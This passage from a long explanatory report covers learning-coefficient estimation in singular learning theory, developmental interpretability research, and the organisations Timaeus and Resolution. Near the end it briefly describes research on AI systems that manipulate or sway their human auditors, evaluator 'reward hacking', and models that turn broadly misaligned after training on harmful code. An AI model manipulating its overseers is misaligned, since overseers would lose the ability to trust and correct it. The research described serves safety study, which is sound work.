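Practical networks have no reference value against which to check an estimate. A 1.9-million-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits had an estimated LLC of about 1,000. Lau and colleagues place more weight on comparisons that change only one factor. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and greater momentum during training were all associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy.

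### The 2025 comparison of samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks to compare five samplers. The samplers were plain SGLD, two versions of it with RMSProp and Adam-like step sizes, and two methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. They tested 100 random problems in each of four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each run used a million data points and 50,000 steps, and the whole study took about 1,000 GPU hours.

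Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, and in many applications the ranking matters more than the actual value.

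The paper favors RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum, while the Adam-like version gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign. RMSProp also gave steadier estimates than plain SGLD for an attention head in a small language model, although there was no true value to compare them with.

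The advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, the upper end of the range that MacKinlay's software covers. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem.

No theorem yet explains why any of these samplers work. Standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $M$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2M$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. Earlier results show that even SGLD with exact gradients diverges on such losses. In practice the samplers often stay near $w^*$ long enough to give good estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open question which region the samplers effectively cover.

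### MacKinlay's lambda_hat

MacKinlay's software, lambda_hat, benchmarks LLC estimators on "small but non-trivial neural networks" of up to about 100,000 parameters, according to the documentation in the danmackinlay repository. At that size, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can supply the "true" LLC as a reference value, so the benchmark does not need exact formulas for deep linear networks. The software uses existing packages for sampling and diagnostics, and users can run the samplers across different network and dataset sizes. The documentation explains how to run these comparisons but gives no results.

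HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the endpoint using a rule that corrects for the simulation's numerical error. With enough time, it samples the intended posterior without the step-size bias of SGLD. But it needs gradients over the full dataset at every point along the path, and according to the documentation, it will likely become impractical as the network or dataset grows.

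This approach is attractive because it allows realistic networks. A ReLU unit that never activates leaves its outgoing weights free to take any value, and deep linear networks have no such units. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks may not capture every form of degeneracy and call for a wider set of benchmarks.

Its weakness is that HMC may itself explore a degenerate surface badly. Hoffman, Radul and Sountsov note in *An Adaptive MCMC Scheme for Setting Trajectory Lengths in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that HMC's performance depends strongly on the step size and on how long each simulation lasts. In the cross example, the corridor of good parameters in the hot posterior at 10,000 data points has a half-width of about 0.02 at the end of an arm and nearly 0.2 near the centre. A step short enough for the narrow part is slow in the wide part, and the particle has to reach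 the centre before it can change arms. Comparing several runs can reveal disagreement between them but not a region that all of them missed.

Even perfect HMC would not return λ itself. On the cross, it would converge to 0.39, the correct value of the estimator at 10,000 data points. HMC can therefore show how much error SGLD adds, while an exact formula can also show how far the estimator's correct value is from λ. A thorough benchmark would use both. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, and proposes using the results to calibrate samplers. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests estimation on $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, with an unknown constant and random noise added to the measured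 loss.

For larger networks there are bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives ceilings for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, which could expose an estimate that is too high. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* offers a more general check based on $d_1$, the rank of the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\frac{d_1}{2} \le \lambda \le \frac{d_1}{2} + \frac{d-d_1}{4}.$$

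For a network with 100,000 parameters and a rank of 10,000, λ must lie between 5,000 and 27,500. Checking an estimate against this range would catch a gross error but would not help in choosing between two plausible samplers.

### Vaintrob's objection

Accurate sampling would not show whether SLT's interpretation of $\hat\lambda$ is correct. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the estimator measures something real, but that singularities often do not explain its value in realistic networks. Besides the general complaints about finite data and inexact singularities covered earlier, the post gives two specific cases.

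The first is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Researchers often use this task to study grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, which describes a wide network by the statistical distribution of its neurons. To a first approximation, each neuron's input weights are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer by averaging over many neurons. The free energy then behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom, and it is not determined by a basin around a singularity. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the analysis.

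Vaintrob adds that the leading term in this analysis is a numerical integral, whereas λ must be a rational number. This point is weaker than the argument that the free energy has a different source, because a finite-data estimate need not be rational even when SLT is exactly right, as the 0.39 for the cross shows.

The second case is a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a weight matrix taken from a real model, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. SLT makes a special prediction when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, most singular values roughly follow a power law, $s_i = i^{-\alpha}$, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 100th value is 0.16 and the 1,000th is 0.06, with no gap between them. Smaller values become detectable as the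 amount of data grows, so there is no natural rank to use in the formula. According to Vaintrob, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy even to first order, though the post leaves out much of the supporting mathematics.

This case matters for the deep linear benchmarks, which lower the rank by making some singular values exactly zero. They test the estimator where SLT's assumptions hold, so its success on them does not answer Vaintrob. The post includes two possible replies: the singular values outside the power law may matter most, or LoRA may be a poor model of learning in general. Either could be right, but each would need evidence from realistic networks.

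Vaintrob still values the measurements, and would rather describe $\hat\lambda$ in physical terms, as a heat capacity. In work with Nina Panickssery on modular addition, Vaintrob found that $\hat\lambda$ tracked the description length of what a network had learned, whether the network generalised or only memorised. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a project from a Melbourne hackathon, applied the sampling method of Lau and colleagues to the same task.

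An HMC reference suits this reading well, because it checks the measured quantity without assuming that a singularity explains it. It could also help test SLT's prediction that $\hat\lambda$ levels off as the data grow, apart from slow drifts like the one on the cross. Vaintrob disputes this prediction and maintains that in the regimes of interest $\hat\lambda$ does not level off, even approximately. Users can vary the dataset size in lambda_hat, so they could look for the levelling-off in small nonlinear networks, provided that HMC explores them properly.

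## The pages on developmental interpretability and alignment research

Researchers in developmental interpretability estimate the LLC at checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, and look for times when the network's internal structure changes. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the agenda after the first summit on SLT and alignment. Most interpretability research analyzes finished networks, but the paper proposes studying structure as it forms, in the hope that each change is simple enough to understand by itself.

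Dan MacKinlay's page on this subject covers abrupt transitions, critical learning periods and joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA) across seeds. It also discusses singular learning theory (SLT).

### Transitions, critical periods and trajectories

A very small network can change abruptly. MacKinlay has a separate page on deep linear networks, which covers "mode-by-mode learning", and the two-weight network from earlier gives the simplest case. Suppose it must now learn to predict $sx$, where $s$ is the strength of a pattern in the data. Its loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-s)^2$. If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps, their product $a = w_1w_2$ changes at the rate

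$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

At first $a$ grows slowly because its growth is proportional to $a$. Then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and most of the rise happens between times 2.4 and 4.6. A pattern of strength 0.25 is half learned only at time 11. A network learning both patterns side by side has a loss curve with two drops and a plateau between them.

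The dataset never grows in this example and there is no posterior, whereas in the earlier model-selection example the preferred solution changed because more data arrived. Researchers call both kinds of event phase transitions, and a sudden drop in a training curve is not enough to tell which kind has occurred. The theory behind the LLC also assumes a local minimum, but on the plateau the weights for the weaker pattern are near a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall.

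*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* defines critical learning periods as periods early in development when a temporary sensory deficit can permanently affect behavior and learned representations. For example, if an image classifier is given blurred pictures for too long at the start of training, later training on sharp pictures does not fully repair the damage. The effect appears even in deep linear networks, so it requires neither biology nor nonlinear units. The same training examples can therefore have different effects depending on when they appear in training.

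Trajectory PCA turns a training run into a path. A researcher gives every checkpoint the same inputs and records its outputs as a list of numbers, making each checkpoint a point in a space with many dimensions. PCA then finds the few directions in which the points vary most. For the network with two patterns, the path runs from (0, 0) almost to (1, 0) in the first stage, then turns towards (1, 0.25) in the second.

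A joint analysis puts the checkpoints of several runs into one calculation so that their paths share the same axes. Comparing outputs is easier than comparing weights, because two runs with different random seeds may store the same function in differently ordered units. But a smooth curve is weak evidence of development, because PCA also turns a random walk in many dimensions into neat waves, with about 76% of the variation in the first two components.

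### In-context learning in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the development of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of an input to predict later parts. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a passage, a model can predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

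They trained two transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression. Each of its inputs was a list of examples generated by a hidden linear rule with some noise. The rule changed from one list to the next, so the network had to infer it from the examples in that list.

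The first version of the work used both the LLC and trajectory PCA to find stages, but the later version relies mainly on the LLC. The researchers divided training at points where the LLC curve levelled off or turned, then used separate tests of behavior and internal structure to find out what had changed. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion post, emphasizes that the probes do not depend on the model or data, so a researcher can use them without knowing in advance which ability to look for.

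The language model went through five periods. Attention heads, mentioned in the table, are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use.

| Training steps | Main change | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which words tend to follow which | Rises |
| 900–6,500 | Learns longer common phrases | Rises |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous word | Falls slightly |
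| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | Rises |
| 17,000–50,000 | Further gradual improvement | Rises slightly |

In the Lovelace example, induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They depend on the heads from the third period, which record what each word followed, so it makes sense that induction heads form later.

The regression network first learned to guess zero, the best answer available without using the examples, and had learned to use them by about step 40,000. From then until about step 320,000 its loss hardly changed, which on its own would suggest that training had finished, but the LLC fell and the network became worse at handling inputs unlike those in its training data.

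Hoogland, Wang and colleagues call their results suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked, which is fair. The LLC usually rises as a network learns more, so a rise that coincides with a new ability is not surprising. The plateaus and falls are harder to explain this way. The experiments show that the changes happen together, but not that degeneracy drives development or that these periods are the phase transitions of Bayesian theory. Both networks are also tiny by current standards.

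In a paper released in October 2024, researchers applied refined versions of the LLC to individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer. To measure one head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as code, to see what the head had specialized in. The heads gradually took on different roles, and the LLC curves helped the researchers discover a circuit for "multigrams", common sequences of words that may have gaps.

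Each of these values describes a head's role given the rest of the network, and they do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. At the centre of the cross, for example, one weight has no effect on the loss when the other is frozen at zero, so each weight alone has a coefficient of zero, although the pair has a coefficient of ½.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, from January 2026, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper proves that the LLC governs how a Bayesian posterior over policies concentrates, and predicts a progression from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. An agent trained by gradient descent in a small grid world followed this pattern, with regret falling in steps as the LLC rose. LLC estimates also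 revealed the transitions when the researchers used only situations where the old and new policies performed equally well. This matters for safety because two systems can behave alike in every test and still differ in how they choose their actions. However, the experiment's grid world is much simpler than the settings in which commercial AI agents operate.

### From detecting structure to shaping it

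Timaeus wants to use such measurements to influence what a network learns. The steps are to detect when a structure forms, find out which training data affect it, and change the data so that a better structure forms. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, compares the present state of AI to the early steam engine. He says that preventing disasters in the Industrial Revolution required a scientific understanding of the engines.

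The second step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a small share $h$ of new data replaces part of the training data. The loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L(w)$ is how much higher the loss of parameter $w$ is on the new data than on the old. Let $\phi(w)$ be some measure of a structure inside the network. Differentiating its posterior average gives the susceptibility,

$$\chi = \left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\right|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

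The covariance shows whether parameters with more of the structure also do better on the new data. If they do, adding that data strengthens the structure. Researchers can estimate the covariance from the same kind of samples they use to estimate the LLC, without retraining the network for each change to the data.

Wang and Murfet's paper "Patterning", listed under January 2026 on the community site *Developmental Interpretability*, reverses this calculation. Suppose one extra unit of code strengthens structure A by 2 and structure B by 1, while one extra unit of dialogue strengthens only B, by 1. To strengthen A by 1 without changing B, a developer would add half a unit of code and remove half a unit of dialogue. With many structures and many kinds of data, solving this problem means inverting a matrix.

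Wang and Murfet used the method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a second experiment, networks learned to judge whether brackets were balanced, a task on which different algorithms can achieve perfect training accuracy. One algorithm might track the nesting, while another might only count the brackets and so wrongly accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. The researchers could influence which algorithm the network learned by changing the data.

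Of these results, the bracket experiment is closest to an alignment problem, because developers also want to know which of several rules an AI system has learned when all of them fit its training data. But the researchers already knew the competing algorithms, and nobody has a comparable list for honesty or deception in a large model. The formula also holds only for small changes in the data and describes a posterior near one solution, so a larger change during ordinary training could have other effects.

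The mentor profile *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, from the AI safety training programme MATS, lists research projects that include more direct tests. One project would test whether researchers can predict what fraction of harmful code in the training data produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. A correct prediction made before training would be better evidence for the approach than an explanation found afterwards.

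### Kosoy's reservations

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* for LessWrong's retrospective on posts from 2023. Kosoy called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas, largely because it applies a powerful mathematical tool directly to deep learning. Kosoy also had reservations, but described them as potential weaknesses or minor points.

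Kosoy's first reservation is that the agenda centers on phase transitions. SLT might explain how networks generalize whether or not they go through such transitions, and Kosoy thinks generalization is important enough to be the central focus, because alignment methods have to generalize correctly to new situations. A sufficiently universal theory might even help to infer human values from human behavior, since people also learn.

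There is a strategic argument for the agenda's emphasis on sudden transitions. Observers have time to notice gradual changes and can extrapolate from them. Extrapolation fails at a sudden transition, so those are the moments a safety team most needs to detect. The regression experiment nevertheless supports Kosoy, because it showed a safety-relevant change without a sharp transition. The network lost some of its ability to handle unusual inputs while the LLC fell over hundreds of thousands of steps.

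Kosoy also sees two gaps in the theory. First, it does not relate ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, to the algorithms that engineers use. Kosoy suggests that some geometric quantity might control how quickly a sampler approaches the posterior, much as λ controls how much data a learner needs. Second, the theory does not explain what makes neural networks special among singular models, since singularity alone does not explain why transformers work so well.

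Later work has only partly answered these points. Patterning focuses much more on generalization, as Kosoy wanted. The reinforcement learning paper compares its Bayesian predictions with gradient training, but its theorem still concerns the posterior. Neither explains what distinguishes transformers from other singular models. Kosoy thinks SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers found the missing pieces, so the reservations concern remaining work and are no reason to abandon the approach.

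### From Timaeus to Resolution

Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute formed a non-profit called Sequent. Its founders included Murfet, Hoogland, two other members of Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. About two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. Irving gives two meanings for the new name in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a method of logical proof and the resolution of singularities, the technique that Watanabe's theory takes from Hironaka.

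SLT is now one part of a larger programme. In its founding announcement, Sequent describes a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and says SLT might supply "the knobs" for training but "not the settings for those knobs". The theory may show when an intervention would have the most influence, but it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for. The founders hope that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, will help with the settings.

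The new organization, Resolution, has far more money than a small theory group usually has. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

Some of Resolution's early work concerns the foundations of SLT. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that in October 2026 Resolution used AI agents to formalize Hironaka's theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A researcher and the agents first wrote a detailed 112-page plan. The agents then produced some 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of 135,000 dollars. Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of SLT. It wants to understand sampling better and eventually to use that understanding for patterning. Cheap, reliable proofs could speed up work on the gaps Kosoy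 identified, though researchers would still need experiments to show that a checked theorem about a posterior describes a trained network.

### MacKinlay's proposal and notes

In the failed proposal to Open Philanthropy, MacKinlay planned to work with Murfet on estimating the LLC by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. The proposal's other pathway was a programme on "Bias-Robust Oversight" at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute.

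MacKinlay's lambda_hat addresses the same problem as the LLC pathway. In its documentation in the danmackinlay repository, MacKinlay writes that estimating the coefficient "can be tricky", which is MacKinlay's most direct public comment on the difficulty. The comment does not cover how useful an accurate estimate would be for alignment.

The oversight pathway is closer to a recurring subject in the notebook. One page describes AI systems that can sway their human auditors. Another, on "human reward hacking", proposes a way to detect when evaluators' approval keeps rising although the answers have stopped becoming more correct. A separate proposal derives bounds on how often people need to audit a system that might manipulate them. In these cases the weak point is the human checker, and measuring the network's complexity better would not fix that.

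Sequent's founders later combined the same two fields, SLT and oversight, and argued that each could supply what the other lacks. In his summary, MacKinlay presents them as separate pathways and does not rank them. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later funded Resolution, so the rejection is weak evidence of its view of SLT and no evidence of MacKinlay's.

The ILIAD2 notes put a phase transition in SLT beside a neural-network version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The original conjecture, from the Alignment Research Center, concerns random reversible circuits with $3n$-bit inputs and outputs. It deals with the case where no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. A random circuit should have about $2^n$ exceptions, because $2^{2n}$ inputs end in $n$ zeros and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output.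 For $n = 5$ that is 32 exceptions, and the chance of having none is roughly $e^{-32}$, or one in 80 trillion.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with this property and rejects all explanations for at least 99% of random circuits. Trying every input would take far too long when $n$ is large.

MacKinlay develops the neural-network version on a page called "Coincidences in computation". In this version, the surprising property is that all of a network's outputs are negative, and a short "advice string" helps a verifier certify this. One easy explanation would be a large negative constant added to the final output. The analysis also requires a null model, a description of what random networks normally do, because a network's outputs on similar inputs are related and cannot be treated as independent. Such a certificate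 would be useful for alignment because it could guarantee that a network never produces some output, which testing on examples cannot do.

MacKinlay has published more definite opinions on related questions than on SLT. On one page, MacKinlay argues that advice to move into AI safety is "likely miscalibrated", and writes in the summary that the advice lacks a connection to ground truth. In a LessWrong discussion of how much computing power AI research uses, MacKinlay wrote, about algorithms in general, that telling which advances help capabilities more than safety seems "very important, and also very difficult". Timaeus raised the same concern about its own research when it launched in 2023, warning that fundamental progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could also speed up AI capabilities.
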